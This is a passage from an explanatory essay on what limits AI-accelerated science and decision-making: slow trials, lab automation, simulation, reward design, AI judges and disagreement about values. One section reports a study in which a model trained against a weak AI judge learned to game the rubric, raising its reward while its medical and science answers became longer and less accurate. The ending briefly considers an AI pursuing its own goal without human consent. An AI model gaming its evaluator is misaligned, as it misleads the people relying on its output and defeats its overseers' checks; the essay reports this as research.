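Luuk argues that richer results would reduce the number of tests by only a constant factor, because a researcher who always chooses the best test already needs close to the minimum. But that minimum assumes a separate test for each hypothesis, and one experiment can sometimes confirm several. Researchers who don't always choose the best test have even more to gain from richer results, as the ten mixtures show.

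In medicine, the easiest way to make a trial more informative is to test a better drug. If half of patients recover without a drug and 55% recover with it, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 90% recover with it, about 20 in each group are enough. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because the drugs barely work. Messenger RNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and won approval in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. It also helped that many people were catching the virus, so the trials quickly collected cases to compare.

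Smaller trials reduce the time needed to find patients, but they don't make the disease develop faster. A drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later would still take 20 years to test, unless researchers could find an early sign that reliably predicted dementia. Amodei considers such signs especially important for research on ageing. But to find out whether a sign is reliable, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happens to people.

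Researchers can sometimes make that comparison using old records, without another wait. Before the Swedish trial began, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI system on the stored mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). The cancers had already appeared, so the researchers could check at once whether the AI had marked the right place. But every woman in the study had cancer, so the study couldn't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm.

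A much larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), tested an AI on 115,973 past screening cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per thousand women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read the images. It would also have called back 6.5% of women for further checks, compared with the radiologist's 5.5%. This is good evidence about the AI's own ability but weaker evidence about what happens when radiologists work with it, since they may trust it too much or too little. The Swedish trial could measure this directly.

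Archives help with AI for mammograms because hospitals took the same kind of images before the AI existed, but there is no such archive for a new drug.

### Automated laboratories

Amodei's essay describes an AI that directs the whole research process, choosing experiments and running them through robots or by giving instructions to people. He argues that people who object that AI can analyse biological data but can't produce any are imagining the wrong kind of system. An AI that runs experiments could remove a lot of delay. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week works more than four times as long as a person who works 40.

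How much automation speeds up an experiment depends on what takes up the time. An experiment might need one day to prepare and six days for cells to grow, and the results might then wait a week until a busy scientist can study them and plan the next step. An automated laboratory could cut those 14 days to little more than six, after which faster robots would make almost no difference. Another reader in the same discussion of Amodei's essay suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, but the speedup in this example is about 2.3-fold. Automation alone could make an experiment ten times faster only if people's work, and waiting for people, took up at least 90% of the time.

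A more sensitive instrument could shorten the experiment further. If the cells double once a day, an instrument that can detect an effect in an eighth as many cells saves three days of growth, so the experiment takes three days instead of six. Intelligence can therefore speed up a laboratory in two ways. Removing the delays that people cause gives a large gain once. Inventing measurements that need less time or material can give repeated gains with no obvious limit, though each new method needs checking against an old one.

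Automation could also recover some tacit knowledge. A robot does only what its instructions specify, so if they leave out the length of a wire, the experiment fails and someone has to find out why. Once the instructions work, other laboratories with the same robot can copy them exactly, without the personal contact that Collins's laser builders needed.

Building enough of these laboratories is itself slow. They need equipment, space and often permission, none of which becomes cheaper as quickly as AI does. Luuk points out that running experiments on a very large scale first requires a lot of control over physical resources. Amodei's five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists, and some of that time would be spent building the laboratories.

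### Replacing experiments with simulations

If a computer could simulate an experiment accurately, a slow physical test would become a fast digital one. In Luuk's model, that would be like moving from the version where the perfect chooser takes 902 units of time to the one where it takes 9.4.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to this idea well before the current generation of AI. He argued that a program learning inside a simulation can discover only what the simulation represents accurately, and that people can accurately simulate very little of the world. His example was genetic programming, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best. After about 20 years of work on it, the computer scientist John Koza had roughly 20 useful inventions, most of them involving electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo therefore expected large gains in a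 few fields and small ones elsewhere, with the gains spreading slowly as simulations improved. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* similarly objects that accurate simulations themselves need a lot of real-world data.

Weather forecasting both supports and weakens this objection. Nobody gave the neural networks the equations of the atmosphere, so apparently people don't need to understand a system fully before a computer can learn to imitate it. But the networks needed decades of measurements, and without something more accurate to compare them with, no one would have noticed that they miss the rapid growth of small errors.

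In biology, the best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Amodei takes it as a sign of what AI could do across the field. Jones, by contrast, points out that finding a protein's shape is only one step in designing a drug, and that speeding it up hasn't made the whole process much faster. These views are compatible, because AlphaFold shows that computation can replace some laboratory work that scientists once thought unavoidable, but drug developers still have to wait for the steps it doesn't cover.

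Even an inaccurate simulation can save a lot of work if researchers use it to decide what to test. Suppose that one compound in 1,000 works, and that a simulation flags 90% of the compounds that work and 1% of those that don't. About one in 12 of the flagged compounds will work, so the laboratory has to test about 12 for each success instead of 1,000. In Luuk's terms, the simulation has made the researcher much better at choosing, but each remaining test still takes as long as before.

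A simulation could replace those tests too only if it were accurate enough for people to rely on it without checking. People may not trust even a very successful theory that much. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't count it as a discovery until they detected it in 2012. A medical regulator would presumably want a simulated patient to predict the results of many real trials before accepting it in place of a real trial. Drug companies already have results from thousands of past trials, including failures they never published. If they agreed to release those results, much of the checking could start without waiting for new patients.

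## Can AI keep improving where answers cannot be checked?

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from systems trying things and finding out what worked, which requires a way to check the results. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer within seconds. The question of whether a drug prevents dementia has a right answer, but finding it may take decades. In other work, such as arguing a legal case, many answers are acceptable and experts rank them differently. Some disagreements arise because people want different things, and checking would not settle those.

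### How training on a check works

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes by checking an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the examples of checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known result and whether a software fix passes its tests. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, because it tries its own approaches and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

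*Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a simple form of the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a common version of the training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it. The program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones slightly less likely. It repeats this over thousands of problems.

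All of the learning comes from differences between attempts. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are correct, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The model therefore has to practice on problems it sometimes solves. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept only programming exercises on which the model being trained scored at most 40% and a stronger model scored at least 70%. Their models improved on easy and medium problems from programming contests but solved none of the hard ones.

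Without a way to check answers, the program cannot compute this reward. Ord suggests that performance "may plateau" in such fields, and that even unlimited computing power might not help if current training methods give the system nothing to learn from. A capability explosion, measured by efficiency, could then end with AI still worse than people at some kinds of thinking. Ord offers this as a possibility and doesn't test it.

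### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when good checks are available. A few years ago people mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in the few months before December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal versions of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

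*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21% of the hundreds of AI results that OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute force. The release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

OpenAI's release illustrates why the reliability of a check matters. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced full or partial solutions to 372. A judge who accepted all of these, but also one in ten of the failed attempts, would have let through about 363 worthless papers, almost as many as the good ones. If the model had succeeded on only 1% of the problems, ten out of every eleven accepted papers would have been worthless. Harder problems therefore require a judge who makes fewer mistakes. Proof checkers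 such as Lean, which test every step of a proof written in a special language, make almost no mistakes.

Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three papers and 14 others needed repairs. These 17 papers were less than 5% of the total, which suggests that the model could usually write a sound argument even when no computer had checked all of it.

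Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians don't have to wait for new data about the world, and people had already decided which problems were worth solving. We therefore can't tell from AI's record in mathematics how much of its success came from the checks alone.

### Waiting for the outcome

Where a right answer exists but takes years to appear, waiting for it would make training impossibly slow, because each adjustment starts from the model that the previous one produced. Li and colleagues used 256 answers for each adjustment and made up to 500 adjustments. If it took two years to learn whether an answer was right, developers could wait for all 256 results at the same time, but 500 adjustments in a row would take 1,000 years.

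Developers can test a model's predictions without waiting for new results by using trials that have already finished, as long as the model hasn't read about them. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build a test from documented failures, including medical practices that later trials overturned and psychology findings that other researchers couldn't replicate. In the test, a model proposes a research idea, which is then checked against past results to see whether they already rule it out. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 out of 100 on the harder of two versions, though it may have remembered some of the failures. A test like this can steer a model away from ideas already known to fail, but it can't evaluate ideas that nobody has tried or account for failures that researchers never published.

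Outcomes also depend on luck. A lawyer can write a good argument and lose because the facts were bad. If better writing raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, detecting the improvement from results alone would take about 1,560 cases with the better writing and 1,560 without it. A trial of the weak drug discussed earlier needs the same number of patients.

Still, outcomes have a big advantage over expert opinion because they can prove the experts wrong. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that commentators took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won. A program trained to please those commentators would have learned to avoid the move.

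### Rubrics and AI judges

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that sorting legal requests by area of law has clear correct answers, but preparing a legal filing doesn't, because reasonable people can disagree about strategy. They argue that the tasks that would change the profession most if automated are also the hardest to evaluate. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they think this showed very little about its ability to practise law.

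Their argument is mainly about measurement, and an AI might write excellent legal filings even if no test could show that they were excellent. But if AI can only improve at tasks that someone can score, the difficulty of measuring good legal work would also limit how good AI becomes at it.

Parts of a filing are easy to check. A computer can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the document is short enough for the court. Rubrics extend this approach to qualities that need judgement. A rubric lists criteria with weights, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

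$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge marks the answer as meeting it and 0 otherwise. A filing that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 gets a reward of 0.8.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes rubrics as useful even where automatic checks exist. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Training on rubrics alone can also work. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on about 400 prompts, with an average of seven expert-selected criteria per prompt. On a separate instruction-following test, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction, though the largest gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

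A model can also learn to score higher with an AI judge without getting better at the task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with one AI judge grading its answers. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. When the training judge was weak, the model's rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

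Many of the judge's errors were simple. When a criterion required two things, the judge often gave credit for meeting just one, and it sometimes credited claims that the model had only hinted at. A stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors. With that judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19 to 28% in science, and neither rate rose during training.

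Even a judge who applies a rubric perfectly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical experiment with the stronger judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead someone.

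This is good evidence that rubrics can fail, but weaker evidence that they must. The model was small and old, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. All the judges were AI systems, although they agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as much as human graders agree with one another. Using a stronger judge also helped a lot. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points on a seven-point scale with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

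Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training with a weak judge has stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks while the model is still learning what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so developers could have stopped training then. That would prevent some of the damage, but they would still need a better judge to improve the model further.

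Li and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a real check with an AI judge. Their method normally ran a model's code to decide which exercises were suitable for training. Training with this check raised the model's average score across three programming tests from 21.0 to 34.0. When an AI judge assessed the code without running it, the average reached only 25.0, and training lowered the score on one of the tests from 36.8 to 28.0. AI judges ought to be strong at programming, so this result is discouraging for fields where nobody can check an answer by running it.

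### Learning from preferences

Developers can also show people two answers and ask which is better. People can't compare every answer that a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. A standard formula is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where r is the score that the reward model gives each answer. If the scores are equal, the chance that someone prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The model in training then tries to produce answers with high scores. *Writing-Zero* instead describes an AI judge that critiques two pieces of creative writing and picks the better one, and uses the judge's choices to train a writing model.

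It is often easier to recognise a better answer than to write one, so a model trained on preferences could surpass the people who judged it. But this training doesn't reward improvements that those people can't see, and it may teach the model to avoid ones that look like mistakes, as AlphaGo's move did.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on human preferences with rewards from automatic checks. They trained copies of the same small model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended requests, and a reward model based on human preferences scored its replies. A third trained on a mixture of both kinds of prompt, with the reward model scoring all its replies.

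| Training | Mathematics test (MATH500) | Programming test (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Both kinds of prompt with a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. Training on checked mathematics made the model much better at open-ended requests, but training on open-ended requests helped about twice as much. More surprisingly, a model trained without any checked answers became almost as good at mathematics as one trained only on checked answers. The model trained on checked answers had a clearer advantage on the hardest problems, which came from a competition for strong American school pupils.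 It scored 14.3 on these, compared with 11.7 for the other model.

Scores on open-ended requests also kept rising as the training set grew, from 34.8 with 1,000 open-ended prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more training steps. These results suggest that AI can still improve when there is no verifiable reward. They don't show how far the improvement would go, because the best of these models was still far behind the leading systems.

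The open-ended scores also came from an AI judge, which might favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. With a different judge, the gap was smaller (21.9 against 8.9), but the order was the same. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since AI judges also rated their model highly while its answers became less accurate.

### Does skill carry over?

If skills learned on checkable tasks transferred fully to other tasks, the lack of checks there would hardly matter. Yin and colleagues found substantial transfer, at least in small models. But some of the improvement may come from abilities the models already had, which almost any training would bring out. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially even when the rewards were spurious.

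*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes more specifically what transferred when a larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, was trained on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks with hidden checks on the finished work. The model improved by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points on all six tests, including two that it took with software it had never used in training. On one of those two, it finished five tasks out of 20, up from one. A comparison of its work before and after training suggested that it had gained little new knowledge of the subject but had learned "a way of finishing work".

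Habits like these should be useful in almost any field. A model that has learned to persist with a task and follow instructions would probably write better legal filings, but its training would not have taught it which arguments persuade a judge.

Choosing what to work on may transfer less well. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to design a test for other AI systems without human direction, and the result was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Opus 5 scored 66 on one of the tests that the agent built with detailed human instructions. The comparison includes only one undirected run, and Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

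The evidence favours partial transfer. Reasoning and working habits carry over, so progress in formal domains should raise ability in many other fields. AI still needs feedback from a field to improve at the skills specific to it. Ord's plateau is therefore more likely in those skills than in open-ended work as a whole.

### When experts disagree

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that compares AI with professionals on realistic work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, set tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI had reported that its own GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

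The graders often disagreed with one another, and their rate of agreement was also about 71%. How much this matters depends on why they disagreed. One possibility is that one piece of work really was better and the graders sometimes missed it. If each grader independently picks the better piece with probability a, two graders agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 71% then means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. An AI whose work was always slightly better than the expert's would win only 82% of the comparisons, so its score could level off while its ability kept rising. But larger improvements are easier to see, and developers can use more graders. The majority of five such graders would be right 96% of the time.

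Random mistakes like these would slow training without stopping it. Better work would still earn more reward than worse work on average, but the difference would be about 65% as large as with perfect graders, so the model would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found were very different because they were all in the same direction. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, the model will learn to write longer answers, and more comparisons will make it learn this faster.

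The other possibility is that the graders have different tastes. For example, half of lawyers might consistently prefer an aggressive filing and half a conciliatory one. A reward model trained on all their choices would give the two styles the same score, and adding more lawyers wouldn't change that. Nobody could then say which of two excellent filings was better, so there would be no top score to reach.

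An AI could still improve a lot despite this. It could learn both styles and ask the client which to use. Lawyers who disagree about the best filing will presumably agree that many others are bad, so their judgements could train an AI at least until they could no longer tell which filings were better. After that, their preferences would not help it improve, and developers would have to look at which filings won. They might need thousands of cases to detect a small improvement.

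## What can intelligence settle when people disagree about values?

Court rulings can eventually show which style of legal filing wins more cases. But no result can settle a disagreement between people who agree on every fact and still want different things.

A hypothetical health authority has £12 million left in its budget and three proposals that would each use all of it. Hip replacements for older patients would add 2,000 years of healthy life in total, counting relief from severe pain as a gain in health. A drug for a rare, fatal disease would give 40 children about 40 more years each, or 1,600 in total. A clinic in a poor district, where people die unusually young, would add 1,500. The three committee members making the choice all trust these figures. One wants the most health for the money and favours the hip replacements. Another thinks saving children from an early death matters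 more than relieving pain, and the third wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor districts.

Suppose a year gained by one of the children counts w times as much as a year gained through surgery. The drug then beats the hip replacements if 1,600w is more than 2,000, that is, if w is above 1.25. Dasey's third limit concerns numbers like w. A survey could find the average w among taxpayers, but it couldn't establish whether the committee should use that average.

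### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called such questions wicked problems. They used "wicked" to mean tricky, and contrasted these problems with tame ones, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. With a tame problem, everyone knows what the task is and can tell when it is finished. Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, not true or false. Many people have a right to judge them, and nobody has the authority to decide what counts as correct.

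Each attempt to solve a wicked problem also changes it. A city that builds a motorway to see how it works can't easily undo the result, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. If the health authority opens the clinic, patients will come to rely on it, and next year's committee will face a different choice.

Rittel and Webber thought optimisation could help only after people had made the most important decisions. Before a computer can search for the best plan, someone has to decide which plans it may consider and how to score them, and they regarded this as the wicked part. A more powerful computer could find the best budget for any value of w, but the committee would still have to choose w.

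Several of the ten properties on their list have more to do with missing facts than with values. In one example, a city hires more police and then records more arrests but also more crimes. Supporters of the policy can always say that crime would have risen even faster without it. Whether they are right is a question of cause and effect, which the city could largely answer by first adding police only in some randomly chosen districts. Rittel and Webber also say that nobody can fully judge a policy until all its consequences have played out, which is a problem of prediction. More intelligence could help with both. But even if the committee knew all the consequences, it would still have to decide how to weigh them.

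### When majorities go round in circles

An obvious way to settle the matter is to vote. Suppose the members rank the proposals like this.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hip replacements | Drug | Clinic |
| Second | Drug | Clinic | Hip replacements |
| Third | Clinic | Hip replacements | Drug |

The first and third members prefer the hip replacements to the drug, so the hip replacements win that vote by two to one. The drug beats the clinic by the same margin. But the clinic beats the hip replacements, because the second and third members prefer it. Whatever the committee picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out that the group has no clear favourite even though each member does.

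If the committee votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. If the first vote is between the hip replacements and the drug, the clinic wins in the end. If it is between the drug and the clinic, the hip replacements win, and if it is between the hip replacements and the clinic, the drug wins. A very intelligent chair who knew how everyone would vote could therefore get any of the three chosen, even though none of them is the group's real preference.

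If three people each picked a ranking at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. Dividing money can make cycles much more likely. If the authority instead split the £12 million among three districts, and each representative wanted only to get the most for their own district, a majority could overturn any division. An equal split gives each district £4 million, but two of them would prefer to take £6 million each and leave the third with nothing. The third could then offer one of them £7 million and keep £5 million. Under any division, at least one district gets something, and the other two can always gain by splitting its share.

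### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. When a group has more than two options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
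3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too (weak Pareto).
4. There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the committee found. The members could instead give two points to a first choice and one to a second. This always produces a ranking, and with the preferences in the table all three proposals tie on three points. Suppose the members then change their minds only about the drug. The first and third members now rank it top, and the second ranks it bottom. The drug now has four points, the clinic three and the hip replacements two. The clinic is now ahead of the hip replacements, although nobody changed their mind about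 which of those two was better. The points system therefore breaks the fifth condition.

Since this is a theorem, no superintelligence can find a rule that satisfies all five conditions, but it may not need to. Arrow left out how strongly people prefer things because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules that let people grade the options can avoid his result. An AI might become very good at estimating how much each proposal matters to each person, but someone would still have to decide whether one person's strong preference should outweigh two people's mild ones.

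The theorem also concerns rules that must work for any preferences, and real preferences often have more structure. If the only question is how much to spend on the clinic, and each member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle member's ideal will beat every other amount in a majority vote. It seems safe to conclude from Arrow's theorem that a group sometimes has no single will to discover, and that choosing a voting rule is then partly a choice about values. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, draw what seems a less safe conclusion, that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea.

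### How much evidence is enough?

Some questions that look purely factual also depend on values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953), a philosopher of science, argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

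The same idea fits in a short formula. Let p be the probability that the children's drug is safe, a the harm of approving it if it is dangerous, and b the harm of refusing it if it is safe. Approving the drug does less expected harm than refusing it when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If approving an unsafe drug is as bad as rejecting a safe one, a committee should approve a drug when it is more than 50% likely to be safe. If approving an unsafe drug is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Two members who agree that a drug is 95% likely to be safe could still disagree about whether to approve it, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

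One objection is that scientists can just report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This reply is weaker than the main argument, since a forecaster can give a best estimate without treating it as settled. An AI could give the committee its probabilities and let each member apply their own threshold, which would leave most of the value judgement for the committee to make.

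More evidence can also make the judgement matter less. If further trials raised the probability to 99.9%, members with thresholds of 50%, 90% and 99% would all approve the drug. The problem Rudner describes therefore limits intelligence most where uncertainty is hard to remove.

### Narrowing a disagreement

A more intelligent adviser could help the committee a great deal without choosing its values. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes. Perhaps the third member put the clinic first because of an outdated report on the district's death rate. If a correction led this member to rank the hip replacements first and the clinic second, the hip replacements would beat both rivals and the cycle would disappear. But a correction can also create disagreement if people agreed only because of a false belief.

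An adviser could also find options that everyone prefers. If it found a way to do the same hip operations for £8 million, the authority could spend the other £4 million on a smaller version of the clinic. All three members would presumably prefer that to the original hip proposal, though the second might still rather have the drug. Rittel and Webber observed that nobody can list every possible solution to a wicked problem, so there would be plenty for a machine to find. Eventually the authority would run out of such savings, and any further gain for one group of patients would mean a loss for another.

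Finally, an adviser could expose inconsistencies. The hip replacements cost £6,000 for each healthy year. If the authority already pays £60,000 per healthy year for a cancer drug, moving £1.2 million from that drug to hip surgery would lose 20 healthy years and gain 200. The authority may have a reason to keep funding the drug, but then it is valuing a cancer patient's healthy year at least ten times as highly as a hip patient's. An AI could find every such comparison in a national health budget and ask officials whether they intended it.

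### The Habermas Machine

AI can also draft compromises. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could discuss things under ideal conditions.

About five people at a time privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. People ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new ones. Arrow's theorem applies to simulated elections too, so the designers had to choose which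 of the conditions to give up.

In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine could outperform a professional mediator. The system also gave minorities weight at least in proportion to their size. They made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

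People's own views also moved closer together. On average, the larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves that lead by 40 points, so the effect was roughly one extra person joining the majority in every five groups. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change.

The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The machine also didn't check facts, so a misinformed group could end up with a misinformed statement. People may also endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful, but it wouldn't settle which proposal the health authority should fund.

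### Later experiments

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a decision closer to a health budget in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. AI facilitators joined many of the five-minute discussions. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but groups typically scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement anyway, which left little room for improvement.

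The AI facilitators changed where the money went. With one type of facilitator, the share for a women's charity was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without AI, and with another it was 3.8 points lower. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made people's unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although the number of messages each person sent was no more equal with one. The researchers hadn't planned to analyze individual charities, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

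AI may do more good before a discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Participants then met in groups of three to discuss a policy, such as requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the American health coverage for people on low incomes. A randomly chosen chatbot group had about a 59% chance of scoring higher on discussion quality than a group that had watched an unrelated video. Most of the benefit came in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is a reason for some caution, though the researchers checked a sample of its scores against people's.

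Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a statement written to please thousands of people might say very little. They suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more rounds. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but this structure could distort the result. If each round adopted the majority view, 216 people in the right seats could outvote the other 784. The Habermas Machine drafts compromises instead, which should make such an extreme result less likely.

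*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. The members of a health committee might deliberate very well, understand one another and still vote two to one.

### Could there be a right answer?

Rittel and Webber inferred that no policy could be correct because people judge policies by different standards. Moral realists reject that inference because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, one member of the committee may be right about w. If three astronomers disagree about a star's age, the star still has one. A Condorcet cycle doesn't refute realism either, because it concerns how preferences combine, not whether any of them are mistaken.

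Realists can point out that people treat some moral views as errors. If a member proposed treating patients of only one ethnic group, the others wouldn't see this as a matter of taste. People also change their moral views after hearing arguments, which makes sense if there is something to get right. Opponents reply that people can criticise inconsistency and cruelty without assuming that moral facts exist, and that thoughtful, well-informed people still disagree after centuries of argument. An intermediate position is that morality rules out the discriminatory proposal but leaves the choice among the other three open.

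If realism is true, a more intelligent system might find answers that people have missed. Rudner ended his paper by calling for "a science of ethics", though he expected it to take many generations even to get well under way. A machine might speed this up, but people would find its results hard to check. A proof checker can confirm a theorem from a system that nobody trusts, but no such checker exists for w. If an AI reported that the true value was 1.4, the committee would have to either assess its reasons using their own moral judgement or take its word for it.

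### A system with its own goal

None of this restrains a system that pursues a fixed goal of its own. Each committee member could choose a favourite without contradiction, and the cycle appeared only when they tried to choose together. An AI that aimed to add as many healthy years as possible would pick the hip replacements, and greater intelligence would make it better at cutting their cost and finding the patients who would benefit most. It wouldn't need anyone to agree that its goal was right. The same is true of an AI with a harmful goal, so disagreement about values doesn't limit how capable an AI can become, even if it makes some skills harder to train.

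Disagreement does limit what anyone can truthfully say about the AI's choice. The authority could say that the hip replacements add the most healthy years, but to call them the correct option, it would also have to defend the values behind that choice. Even a good choice is legitimate only if the people it affects have reason to accept how it was made. An AI might predict the committee's vote perfectly, but that wouldn't mean people had consented.

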